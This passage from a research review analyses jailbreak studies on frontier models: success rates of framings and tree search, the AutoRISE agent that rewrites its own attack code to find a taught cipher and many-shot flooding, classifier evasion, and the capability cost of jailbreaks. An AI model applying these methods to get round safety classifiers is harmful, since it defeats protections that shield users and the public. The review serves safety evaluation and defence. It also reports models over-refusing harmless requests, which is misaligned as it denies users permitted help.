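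The six templates include both framings and structural attacks, so Franco's results do not show that structural attacks keep working on stronger models while framings stop working. All six treat every request in the same way. The fixed DAN-style role-play template broke at most 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% to Fable 5, even if it accounted for every template success. But role-play was also among the approaches available for one-shot persuasion, which broke 7.63% of requests to Fable 5.1. According to Franco, plausible professional framings tend to work on that model, such as a novelist writing a violent scene or a compliance team modelling fraud. These framings are familiar, but the attacker model wrote each prompt to suit a particular request.

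Franco does not separate the persuasion results by approach, so it is unknown how much of this success is due to role-play itself. Franco also did not run the templates on Fable 5.1, the model where persuasion worked best, so fixed and fresh role-play cannot be compared directly on that model.

A much smaller test also found that fresh framings can work on strong models. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports five conversations with each of three models, in which an attacker model wrote the prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a fully harmful answer on the first turn in two of its five conversations, once to a request framed as graduate research and once to a request framed as a network test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was jailbroken once, by the same research framing, and GPT-5.2 once, on the second turn. Two successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%, so these results cannot rank the models.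 Gemini also had an easier test, because the attacker model refused to write a prompt on three of Gemini's ten possible turns.

### Why the newest Claude model did worst

The only attacks Franco ran on all three Claude models were one-shot persuasion and tree search. Their combined success rates were 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. The newest model, Fable 5.1, was therefore the most vulnerable to these attacks, although its predecessor, Fable 5, had been the least vulnerable.

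Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate however many of the five judges must agree that an attack succeeded, but the order of the other two models depends on that number. If two votes are enough, Opus 4.8 has a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1, at 9.91% compared with 9.75%. If three or more votes are needed, Fable 5.1 has the higher rate. When all five judges must agree, the rate is 4.11% for Fable 5.1 and 1.37% for Opus 4.8.

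The models also had different weak points, which an overall ranking hides. Against Opus 4.8, the two attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time on phishing and ransomware requests and 21.9% of the time on exploit development, while their success rates against both Fable models were at or near zero. They succeeded 45.6% of the time on psychological manipulation against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, where the attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time. On child safety, tree search succeeded 18.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, 10.2% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1.

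Some of the differences in the overall rates come from empty replies, which always count as failed attacks. Franco therefore also calculated the rate among prompts that received an answer:

success rate among answered prompts = overall success rate ÷ share of prompts answered

Tree search on Fable 5 had an overall rate of 5.02%. The model answered about 52% of the prompts, so the rate among answered prompts was 9.7%. The table shows the same calculation for all three models. The shares of prompts answered are calculated from the two published rates.

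| Attack and model | Overall success | Prompts answered | Success among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 84% | 10.1% |
| Tree search, Fable 5 | 5.02% | 52% | 9.7% |
| Tree search, Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 73% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 98% | 3.1% |
| Persuasion, Fable 5 | 0.42% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Persuasion, Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 80% | 9.5% |

The correction almost removes the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 under tree search. Most of Fable 5's advantage there came from leaving about half of the prompts unanswered. The models still differ widely under persuasion. Among the prompts they answered, Fable 5.1 gave harmful help about 14 times as often as Fable 5.

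The corrected rates do not measure how safe a model is in use, since a user who gets no reply gets no harmful help either. They also don't show what the rates would have been if the models had answered every prompt. For Fable 5, 9.7% is too high an estimate for all prompts if the unanswered ones were mainly prompts it would have refused, and too low if they were unusually effective. The models left different prompts unanswered, so their corrected rates are based on different sets of prompts.

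### Partial answers on three commercial models

Franco's judges gave a yes-or-no verdict. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, used a four-level scale instead, from complete refusal (0) to full compliance (3). They tested 13 fixed techniques and the unmodified requests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting from 81 harmful requests. Their ordinary success rate counts only full compliance. The weighted rate also gives credit for partial answers:

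weighted success rate = average level ÷ 3

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju call their approach the Four-Checkpoint Framework. It sorts defences by whether they examine the user's input or the model's output, and by whether they look for suspicious wording or assess intent. The four combinations are the checkpoints, and each jailbreak technique targets one. Because they tested the models only from outside, they present the framework as a useful simplification rather than a description of how the models work.

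In the table, the number before the slash is the rate of full compliance and the number after it is the weighted rate.

| Technique | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 2% / 7% | 2% / 7% | 11% / 21% |
| Altered, split or indirect wording | 3% / 10% | 3% / 8% | 12% / 22% |
| Respectable purpose | 7% / 62% | 3% / 45% | 33% / 72% |
| Respectable purpose and technical format | 61% / 87% | 24% / 51% | 34% / 78% |
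| Respectable purpose and reversed question | 47% / 82% | 39% / 80% | 33% / 78% |

Simple changes to the wording achieved little. Replacing letters with similar-looking symbols and splitting the request into pieces both did worse than the unmodified request on all three models. Claude sometimes remarked on the splitting before refusing. Replacing explicit terms with indirect ones worked somewhat better, with weighted rates between 15% and 34%.

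Framings that claim a respectable purpose, such as research, fiction or crime prevention, seldom led GPT-5 or Claude to comply fully. On that measure they look almost as ineffective as the templates in Franco's study. The weighted rates are much higher, though. GPT-5's full-compliance rate of 7% and weighted rate of 62% imply that about 70% or more of its answers were at level 2, meaning the judge thought they gave most of the requested information. Whether these framings still work therefore depends largely on whether such answers count as successes.

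There are good reasons to doubt the weighted rates. The judge model received the general category of harm but not the original request, so it could not check whether an answer would help with that request. This matters most for the reversed questions, which ask how to detect or investigate a crime instead of how to commit it. A detailed answer may contain information that a criminal could use, but it may also be a reasonable answer to a legitimate question. Huang and colleagues' finding that altered prompts can draw answers to the wrong question also applies here. In addition, the judge was Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models under test, though it agreed with human labels on 91% of 100 sampled answers.

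The high rates of full compliance in the last two rows are harder to dismiss. These prompts were also fixed templates, yet GPT-5 fully complied with them about half the time, so attacks with fixed wording can still work, at least on models from 2025. The prompts combined a respectable purpose with a request for a different kind of answer, and this worked far better on GPT-5 and Claude than the purpose alone. The study did not test the new formats without a respectable purpose, so its results don't show how much each part contributed.

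### Other explanations for the decline

Developers may have trained newer models on the published attacks. WildJailbreak was built to help make models safer, so its prompts are obvious training material. Outsiders can't check what the companies used, but the attack dates in *Jailbreak Foundry* offer some indirect evidence. On GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, an attack from October 2024 still worked 78% of the time, while one from June 2025 never worked. An attack from October 2025 never worked on gpt-oss-120b, which had been released two months earlier, but it worked 94% of the time on GPT-5.1. An attack's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works.

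Still, training on known attacks probably explains part of the decline. In the past-tense experiment, a few hundred training examples were enough to stop the attack. Such training may cover one wording or format and miss another. That would fit both the uneven results for GPT-5.1 and the difference between fixed and fresh framings on Opus 4.8.

Attacks may also succeed less often on newer models partly because these models refuse more requests of every kind. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 models and found that stronger safety alignment went with more refusals of harmless requests. A model can score 99.3 out of 100 for safety alignment while refusing one in three harmless requests. But a general increase in refusals would not explain why GPT-5.1 is immune to some attacks and almost defenceless against others.

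A narrower version of this explanation is more plausible. Models may have learned to treat signs of a jailbreak as a reason to refuse, whatever the request. This would explain why split requests did worse than plain ones on all three commercial models, and why some large open models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues mention this possibility, but suggest that the models may instead have misunderstood the altered prompts or that the judge may have misread the replies. Sending harmless requests in the same disguises would help separate these explanations. Maple and colleagues say they may test refusals triggered by jailbreak features separately in future.

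Safeguard classifiers could also be responsible for the decline in success rates. Deniz and colleagues left the providers' filters on because users normally encounter the models with them. But the 30 rebuilt attacks averaged only 9.1% success on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people can run without OpenAI's own filters, so a large decline probably doesn't require a separate filter. Filters may still explain part of the decline on commercial systems, including some of the empty replies from Fable 5.

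The last alternative is that the apparent setback from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may reflect changes in the test. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacker model. If the newer attacker wrote better prompts, Fable 5.1 would look weaker even with the same safeguards. For tree search, Franco also changed the model that scored replies during the attack, although the five final judges stayed the same.

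Franco argues that the new attacker can't explain the whole difference. A better attacker should have improved both types of attack by similar amounts, but success rose about 18-fold for persuasion and less than twofold for tree search. Success on child-safety requests under tree search also fell by almost half. The uneven rise is not conclusive evidence, because persuasion depends on a single prompt while tree search can recover from a poor one, so a better attacker might help persuasion more. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so. A change of attacker can't explain the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, because both models faced the same one.

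## An experiment in which an agent rewrites its own attack program

Most of the attacks described so far follow a procedure that a person wrote. Even tree search always branches, prunes and rewrites in the same way. In AutoRISE, the Microsoft system that started from the nine seed techniques, a coding agent can change the procedure itself, so the system is a more direct test of what an attacker does when familiar techniques stop working.

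### How the search works

The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6. Gautam and colleagues gave it the attack program, a single Python file, to edit. The original version picks one of the nine techniques and one of eight harm categories, such as weapons or hate speech, has a separate language model write a matching prompt, and sends that prompt to a target model. The agent could change anything in the file, but not the evaluation harness, the code that collects the three judges' verdicts and computes a score.

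In each cycle, the agent reads the latest results, writes a guess about why attacks succeeded or failed, and edits the program to test that guess. The new version runs for five minutes. The agent keeps the edit if the score rises and restores the earlier version if it doesn't. It also keeps a notebook across cycles and can read each technique's success rate, the targets' replies and the judges' reasons.

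The loop is adapted from Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, released in March 2026, in which a coding agent repeatedly tries to improve the training of a small language model.

### Why the score counts more than success

The harness combines five measures, each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × diversity + 0.1 × novelty + 0.1 × category coverage + 0.1 × target coverage

Diversity is the average difference in meaning between the prompts in a cycle, which an embedding model estimates by turning each prompt into a list of numbers. Novelty is the share of prompts that are not too similar to any prompt from the previous three cycles. Category coverage is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and target coverage is the share of target models with at least one.

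If the agent were scored only on its success rate, it could do well by finding one prompt that works on the weakest model and sending small variations of it. Language models also tend to repeat themselves when they rewrite code. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), they repeatedly modified programs in 150 chains of 300 steps, and 71% of the chains produced fewer than 100 different programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that about 30% of the lines added by evolutionary coding agents were identical to lines the agents had deleted earlier.

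The novelty measure only partly solves this problem. It compares the meaning of prompts, not the weaknesses they exploit, so a familiar technique in a new story can count as novel. An old prompt can also count as novel again after three cycles.

Target coverage matters more against well-protected models. With two targets, the first success on a model that no attack has broken adds 0.05 to the score, as much as raising the success rate by about 8 percentage points. An agent that has broken one model therefore has a strong reason to work on the other.

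The rule for keeping edits is vulnerable to chance. Against the frontier models, the program made an average of 34 attempts per cycle. If 1–2% of attempts succeed, at least half of cycles that size will have no successes, and one lucky success can make a useless edit look good. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found a similar problem in automated searches for better agent designs, where noisy evaluations led every search method to choose designs that did worse than a simple majority vote. AutoRISE's agent could partly compensate by reading individual replies.

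### Familiar techniques against moderate-tier models

The first run, AutoRISE-Standard, lasted 36 cycles and targeted GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3. It produced 579 successes in 1,341 attempts, or 43%. Role-play, few-shot poisoning and hypothetical framing accounted for 90% of the successes.

The seed techniques were enough, as Gautam and colleagues conclude, but their original wording produced no successes in the first two cycles. The descriptions of the harm categories were so blunt that the model writing the prompts held back and the targets refused. The agent softened the descriptions and then gave each request a professional persona, which raised the success rate from about 10% to 46–47%. Similarly, fresh framings outperformed fixed templates in Franco's study.

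The agent also raised its success rate by choosing which requests to make. It added a rule that dropped a harm category after 12 failed attempts, and it never succeeded on sexual content. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities, which requires, among other things, the same kinds of harmful goals. The rates during AutoRISE's search do not meet this condition, because the mix of requests changed as the agent edited the program.

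### A cipher and a run of examples against frontier models

The second run, AutoRISE-Frontier, lasted 150 cycles and targeted GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The first four cycles had no successes. A content filter blocked about 35% of prompts before they reached the model, and only about 40% of attempts received a real answer. The agent had not encountered this filter on the moderate-tier models, so comparing the two groups does not separate the effects of safety training and filtering.

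The fifth cycle produced three successes in 66 attempts. For about the next 30 cycles, the agent adjusted the wording, the personas and the mix of techniques, but the success rate rarely exceeded 5%, and the agent estimated the true rate at 1–2%. The rate was low partly because two of three judges had to agree. One judge, GPT-5.2, flagged 10% of the frontier models' replies as harmful, while another, DeepSeek-V3.2, flagged only 0.8%. From cycle 37 to cycle 100, the agent tried ideas from recent research, including automatic rewriting of refused prompts, but none consistently beat the fifth cycle.

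In cycle 101, the agent introduced a cipher that the prompt teaches to the model. The first version succeeded once in 19 attempts on GPT-5.4, hardly better than before. The agent persisted because the replies showed how the attack was failing. In one cycle, GPT-5.4 answered in the cipher and the judges could not read the answer. By cycles 113–116, the cipher succeeded 33% to 60% of the time on GPT-5.4, but it did not work on o4-mini.

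In cycle 121, the agent added an attack for o4-mini called many-shot flooding, which puts a series of example questions and answers before the harmful request. The attack reached a 50–60% success rate on o4-mini by cycles 128–130 but failed on GPT-5.4. The agent then changed the program to send each attack only to the model it worked on.

According to Gautam and colleagues, the two attacks account for 97% of the run's 258 successes, which leaves about eight for all other attacks. But at the average number of attempts per cycle, a 1–2% success rate over the first 100 cycles would have produced 34 to 68 successes. The 97% may refer only to the prompts selected for the final test set. Either way, the two attacks produced most of the successes once the agent had found them.

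### Why the final rates are lower

After each run, Gautam and colleagues removed duplicates from the successful prompts, ranked the rest by severity and kept 200. They sent these prompts to 11 models in three evaluations. The Frontier prompts succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini, far below the best rates during the search.

One reason is that a prompt that works once often fails the next time. When successful prompts were sent again, about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini (the replay rate). Gautam and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models' answers. Selection probably contributes too, because a set of past successes will include some that were lucky and some that the judges wrongly counted as successes.

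The other likely reason is that the set mixes prompts for two different models. Suppose that the replay rates cover only prompts that had worked on the same model, and that prompts made for one model never work on the other. Then the share of the set made for each model is

share of prompts = final success rate ÷ replay rate

This gives shares of 42% for GPT-5.4 and 62% for o4-mini, which add up to 104%, close to the 100% expected if the assumptions are right. An attacker who knew which attack suited which model could therefore expect success rates nearer to 29% and 43% per attempt, and could also try again after a failure. The final rates of 12.2% and 26.8% probably understate how exposed each model was to the attack that suited it.

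### Transfer to other models

Five of the 11 models were held out, meaning that neither run had attacked them during its search.

| Model | Role in the search | Standard prompts | Frontier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Standard target | 91.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard target | 87.0% | 42.0% |
| Grok 3 | Standard target | 86.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | Standard target | 58.0% | 40.5% |
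| o4-mini | Frontier target | 3.0% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Frontier target | 3.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Held out | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | Held out | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Held out | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | Held out | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Held out | 3.0% | 8.5% |

Across all five held-out models, the Standard prompts averaged 40.0% and the Frontier prompts 35.7%. The best of the earlier prompt collections averaged 23.0%, so Gautam and colleagues report a 17-point improvement for the Standard prompts. The comparison somewhat favours AutoRISE, because some of the earlier collections consist of plain requests, and the one rival method that adapts to each target ran for two rounds per prompt, compared with 150 in its original paper.

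Gautam and colleagues also compare the two sets on Grok 4, Kimi-K2.5 and Phi-4-mini, the three held-out models not made by OpenAI. Here the order reverses, and the Standard prompts average 36.3% while the Frontier prompts average 42.2%. The researchers suggest that strong safeguards pushed the agent past tricks that work on only one family of models and towards more general weaknesses.

The evidence for this is thin. The Standard run had already attacked Grok 3, so Grok 4 is not from a new family for that run. Without Grok 4, the averages are 44.0% for the Standard prompts and 41.0% for the Frontier prompts, and the Frontier prompts lose their advantage. Their results do vary much less, from 40.5% to 52.0% across all eight models outside the frontier group. General weaknesses would explain this, but so would a set of prompts in which one kind of attack works on nearly all of these models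 and the other on few of them. The published results don't separate the two kinds of attack, so they can't show which explanation is right.

GPT-5.2 is the only held-out model in the frontier group. The Frontier prompts succeeded on it only 8.5% of the time, but the best earlier collection reached only 1.4%.

### What the search cost

Model usage cost $41.07 for the Standard run and $74.78 for the Frontier run, a total of $115.85. Each success cost about 7 cents in the Standard run and 29 cents in the Frontier run. More than half of the money in each run went to the three judges.

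The true cost was higher, because the breakdown covers the targets, judges, embeddings and prompt-writing model but not the coding agent. Gautam and colleagues also used GPT-4o's prices for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 because they had no public prices for those models. The reported 15.4 hours almost exactly match 186 five-minute cycles, so they apparently exclude the time the agent spent reading results and editing code. Even if the full cost was several times higher, it would still be small for a company or a determined attacker.

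The number of cycles may matter more than the price. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents in commercial use, includes an adapted version of AutoRISE, limited to 20 cycles, as a comparison. The original Frontier run had found neither of its two main attacks after 20 cycles.

### How much the freedom to write code matters

Gautam and colleagues tested whether it helps to let the agent rewrite the whole program. In an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute, they ran three versions of AutoRISE against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. In the first, the agent could change only numbers, such as how often the program used each technique. In the second, it could also write new prompt templates in ordinary language. In the third, it could edit the whole program.

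| What the agent could change | First cycle | Best cycle | Average, cycles 18–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 17.1% | 55% | 46% |
| Numbers and templates | 30.0% | 83% | 64% |
| The whole program | 21.1% | 85% | 79% |

The average success rate in the later cycles rose with each increase in the agent's freedom. The best cycles of the second and third versions were almost equal, so the main benefit of full access was more consistent success. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* similarly found that, in searches for better mathematical bounds, the range of programs a search could reach mattered far more than the search method.

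The exact gaps are uncertain because each version ran only once. The first column gives a sense of the noise. All three versions started from the same program and attacked the same model, yet their success rates ranged from 17.1% to 30.0%. Averaging over 13 cycles reduces this noise, but it can't show how much a second run might have differed.

The third version had two advantages besides its freedom to write code. In its second cycle, the agent used what it had learned in the two main runs, and the success rate rose from 21.1% to 50.0%. The agent could also steer the program away from harm categories where attacks usually failed, which was against the rules for the second version. Some of the 15-point gap between these versions may therefore come from easier requests. Several of the successes that Gautam and colleagues present are requests for security-training material, such as a simulated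 phishing exercise, which a legitimate customer might also want.

With full access, the agent wrote eight pieces of code that generate prompts formatted as official documents, such as peer reviews, incident reports and sworn testimony. Gautam and colleagues call these changes structural because they alter how the program works. But the harmful request stays readable inside the document, so most of these attacks are closer to elaborate framings than to the cipher. Against GPT-4.1, being able to write code mainly helped the agent produce better versions of context camouflage.

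Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the ablation on a frontier model, so it leaves open whether the agent needed this freedom to break the frontier models. The freedom may have mattered more on those models, since code can apply a cipher without errors, while a language model following a written template might make mistakes.

### Did stronger targets cause the change of attack?

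Gautam and colleagues say the attacks in the two main runs differ because the agent uses the seed techniques when they work and has to change the structure of its attacks when they fail.

Part of this claim has good support. The Standard prompts succeeded only 3.0% of the time on each frontier target, so the attacks that worked on the moderate-tier models would not have been enough. The agent had little reason to switch to the new attacks on the four moderate-tier models, because the Standard prompts did better on every one than the Frontier prompts, which succeeded between 40.5% and 52.0% of the time.

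It is much less certain that the failure of the seeds led the agent to these two attacks, because each setting had only one run. The three evaluations measure the stability of the final prompts, not whether a second search would find similar ones. *Claudini* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 in a similar loop to improve algorithms that search for adversarial suffixes. Two independent runs with the same setup produced very different algorithms, although both beat the existing methods.

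Besides their targets, the two AutoRISE runs differed in length and possibly in starting point. The Frontier run was about four times as long, and it was still relying on the seed techniques after 36 cycles, when the Standard run ended. Gautam and colleagues write in the main text that both runs started from the original seed program and shared nothing else, but in the appendix they write that the Frontier run began with the Standard run's final configuration. If the appendix is right, the Frontier agent began with techniques already tuned to weaker models.

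Both runs used the same instruction file, but one part of it applied only to frontier models. It told the agent that standard techniques succeed on these models about 1–2% of the time, and that it must try something new in every cycle and should invent techniques. The agent therefore had an explicit order to abandon the seeds and did not have to infer this from its own failures. It later recorded the same 1–2% figure as the true success rate. Gautam and colleagues may have taken the figure in the instructions from earlier trials.

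The seed techniques may not have been as exhausted as they appeared in the run. The ready-made prompts in JBDistill-Bench averaged 6.0% across the two targets, higher than the agent usually scored in its first 100 cycles. The comparison is rough because the requests were different, but the plateau could be partly due to how well the agent and its prompt-writing model used familiar ideas.

A better test would use several runs of equal length, with the same starting program and instructions, and change only the target models.

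### Were the two attacks inventions?

Gautam and colleagues call the cipher and many-shot flooding structural inventions, but researchers had published both in 2024. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024), Huang, Li and Tang taught models a randomly generated code within the prompt, then sent the harmful request in that code. AutoRISE's cipher works the same way, and Gautam and colleagues call it a "bijection cipher". Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) described prompts with up to 256 invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions. The AutoRISE paper cites neither work.

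The agent's version of many-shot flooding differs from Anthropic's in using only 12 examples, all of them harmless. This variation also had a precedent. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that harmless examples often worked as well as harmful ones on open models, and sometimes better on Llama models.

Both attacks also build on encoding tricks and few-shot poisoning, which the agent started with as seeds. The instructions in the paper's appendix give some further hints but don't describe either attack. They suggest encoding the request as a puzzle and list several standard encodings as examples, but they don't mention teaching the model a new code or putting a long run of harmless examples before the request. The rules for the second version in the ablation name both attacks in order to ban code that builds them. This is only weak evidence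 that the agent was given a hint, because the ablation apparently came after the main runs.

The instructions included more guidance on other steps that look like the agent's own discoveries. They recommended softening the descriptions of harm categories, the change that produced the first successes in the Standard run. They also suggested writing different prompts for different targets, as the agent eventually did with the cipher and many-shot flooding.

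The agent may also have known the 2024 attacks from its training data, since Claude Opus 4.6 is a 2026 model. Its use of recent research in cycles 37–100 makes this more likely, though the published notes do not show where either idea came from.

*Claudini* tested how much such an agent depends on earlier work. With a library of 33 published methods, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the error measure for its attacks to 0.12. When it started with only one method, it got the error no lower than 2.12, even though it had internet access and found another published method online. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. AutoRISE had no comparable run without the encoding and few-shot seeds, so it is unknown whether the agent would have found its two attacks without them.

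The agent's clearest contribution was making known ideas work on particular models. It turned a cipher that had succeeded once in 19 attempts into one that worked up to 60% of the time, and it found that o4-mini needed a different attack. This ability matters to developers testing a model's safeguards even if the agent invented nothing, because an attack published in 2024 still worked on GPT-5.4 after an agent spent about a dozen cycles adapting it.

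## Experiments on ciphers, long example lists and multi-step attacks

AutoRISE's results give little evidence on why its cipher and its long list of examples work. Earlier experiments on both attacks are more informative, because they measured the effect of changing the cipher's difficulty or the number of examples. Researchers have also studied attacks that spread a request over several messages or steps of work.

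### Ciphers taught in the prompt

Teaching a language model a cipher relies on in-context learning, the model's ability to learn a rule from its prompt and apply it. In the bijection-learning study, Huang and colleagues used random codes that replace letters with other letters or with numbers. Each prompt explained one code and gave sample translations before the harmful request. The model answered in the same code, and a program decoded the answer into English.

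For comparison, they sent the same 320 requests in 11 encodings that models had already learned in general training, such as Morse code. A request counted as a success if any attempt worked.

| Model | Newly taught codes | 11 known encodings | New codes tried per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 39.7% | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 27.8% | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20.9% | 20 |
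| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 15.3% | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 28.1% | 40 |

People checked every answer that the model judge marked as harmful, so false successes should be rarer here than in most studies. The comparison is uneven because the new codes had 20 to 40 attempts per request and the known encodings had 11. Retries more than doubled the success rate of a single new code on every model. Even so, a single new code beat all the rival attacks on most models.

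### Why a new code can work where known ones fail

Developers can list the well-known encodings and train a model to refuse harmful requests written in them. They can't do this for random codes, since there are about 4 × 10^26 ways to rearrange the alphabet alone. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, with an almost unlimited supply of unfamiliar inputs. An attacker can also make a taught code easier or harder to match the model's ability, which isn't possible with a fixed encoding such as Morse code.

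Huang and colleagues found that moderately difficult codes worked best. The models usually refused requests in very easy codes, which are close to plain English, and produced gibberish in very hard ones. The models' scores on a general-knowledge test also fell steadily as the codes became harder. They therefore proposed a different explanation, computational overload, in which translating takes up so much of the model's limited capacity that it no longer recognises the request as harmful.

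The evidence is consistent with the overload explanation but does not establish it. Harder codes also bear less resemblance to the safety training data, so mismatched generalisation predicts much the same results. The falling test scores show that translation interferes with other tasks, but not that this interference causes the harmful answers. A better test would pair a harmful request in plain English with an equally demanding harmless task. If adding the task made the model refuse less often, overload would be the better explanation.

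Huang and colleagues also concluded that more capable models are more exposed. In a smaller test with 35 requests and six codes for each, the most capable model in a family tended to have the highest peak attack success rate, and it kept more of its general ability while using the code. The results for all 320 requests fit this conclusion less well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most exposed of the Claude models, but Claude 3 Opus was slightly less exposed than the smaller Haiku, and GPT-4o was less exposed than GPT-4o mini despite facing more codes. This may be partly because the researchers could afford to optimise the attack only on the cheaper models.

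### How defenders responded to ciphers

A safeguard classifier may not understand the code. Huang and colleagues examined this by testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with each of three guard models. Without a guard, Sonnet gave harmful answers to 73.8% of the requests. A guard based on GPT-4o mini lowered the rate by 9 percentage points and blocked 12% of harmless requests. A second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered it by 10 points and blocked no harmless requests. The guard based on Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly every attack but also blocked 96% of harmless requests.

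Huang and colleagues treat the Haiku result as a failure. However, the harmless requests were also written in the invented code, and hardly any ordinary customers write to a chatbot that way. For many products, refusing all coded conversations may be a defence with little downside, and it doesn't require a guard that can read the code.

Anthropic trains its input classifiers to block ciphers, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Attackers responded by scattering pieces of a request through harmless material, so that nothing looked like a cipher until the model put the pieces together in its reply. The newer classifier reads the reply alongside the prompt, so it can catch the request at that point.

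Human attackers tested both designs with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the newer one. The newer design's rate was about half the older one's, but with only two cases, chance could easily explain the difference.

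### What a jailbreak costs in capability

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still get a poor answer, because the model has to decode, reason and encode at the same time. Researchers call the loss a jailbreak tax, and usually express it as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

capability loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much performance Claude Opus 4 lost under two attacks that split up the request and disguise the answer. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other, relative losses of about 56% and 34%. If losses this large were typical, ciphers would be much less dangerous than their success rates suggest.

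Large losses of accuracy under jailbreaks are not typical of the strongest models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had been attacking Anthropic's safeguards. The paper used five sets of harmless biology questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, with no limit on its reasoning length, lost only 7.7% and still scored higher under the jailbreaks than Sonnet 4.5 did without any.

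Much of the difference arises because Haiku 4.5 could not read several of the ciphers that Opus 4.5 decoded, and a model cannot answer a question it misreads. The loss from ciphers shrank gradually from weaker to stronger models. The loss from role-play, injections and other attacks that leave the question readable was already small in every model above Haiku.

The loss was larger on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the science questions that demand the most reasoning and 12.0% on questions that mainly test recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40% on average. A jailbreak may therefore weaken a model much more on a long project than on a request for a fact.

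Zhu and colleagues measured capability separately from whether a jailbreak gets past the safeguards, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Some complex ciphers got past them on 52% to 92% of a small set of harmful biology prompts, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Other attacks can avoid this trade-off between evasion and quality. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for a string of text that misleads the classifier, leaves the question readable. It got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

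The small loss on Opus 4.6 is hard to reconcile with the overload explanation. If a model can decode a message and still reason almost as well as usual, it should have enough capacity left to notice that the request is harmful. When a cipher works on such a model, gaps in safety training seem a more likely cause, unless the attacker has chosen a much harder code. The published results don't show how much AutoRISE's cipher reduced the quality of GPT-5.4's answers.

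### Many-shot prompting and its power law

Many-shot prompting is few-shot poisoning with many more examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. It uses in-context learning and doesn't disguise any of the text. In Anthropic's 2024 study, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. About 128 examples were enough to change how every model tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, answered yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy.

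The attack became practical because developers lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. During 2023, the longest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million.

The examples do not have to be about the same subject as the request. For requests about deception, a mix of examples from other harmful subjects worked about as well as examples about deception, but examples about discrimination alone did not work. This helps attackers who want dangerous technical knowledge, because they can't write realistic examples of it but can easily write examples about other subjects.

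The effect grows with the number of examples in a regular way. If P(n) is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after n examples, then, averaged over many requests,

−log P(n) = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side gets smaller as the harmful answer becomes more likely. C sets the level of the curve, α sets how steeply it falls as examples are added, and K is the part that remains however many examples are added. When K is zero, the relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

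The table illustrates this with made-up numbers and K set to zero. The original model has C = 10 and α = 0.5. One defence doubles C, and the other halves α.

| Examples in the prompt | Original model | C doubled | α halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67% | 0.0045% | 0.085% |
| 16 | 8.2% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 64 | 29% | 8.2% | 2.9% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 8.2% |

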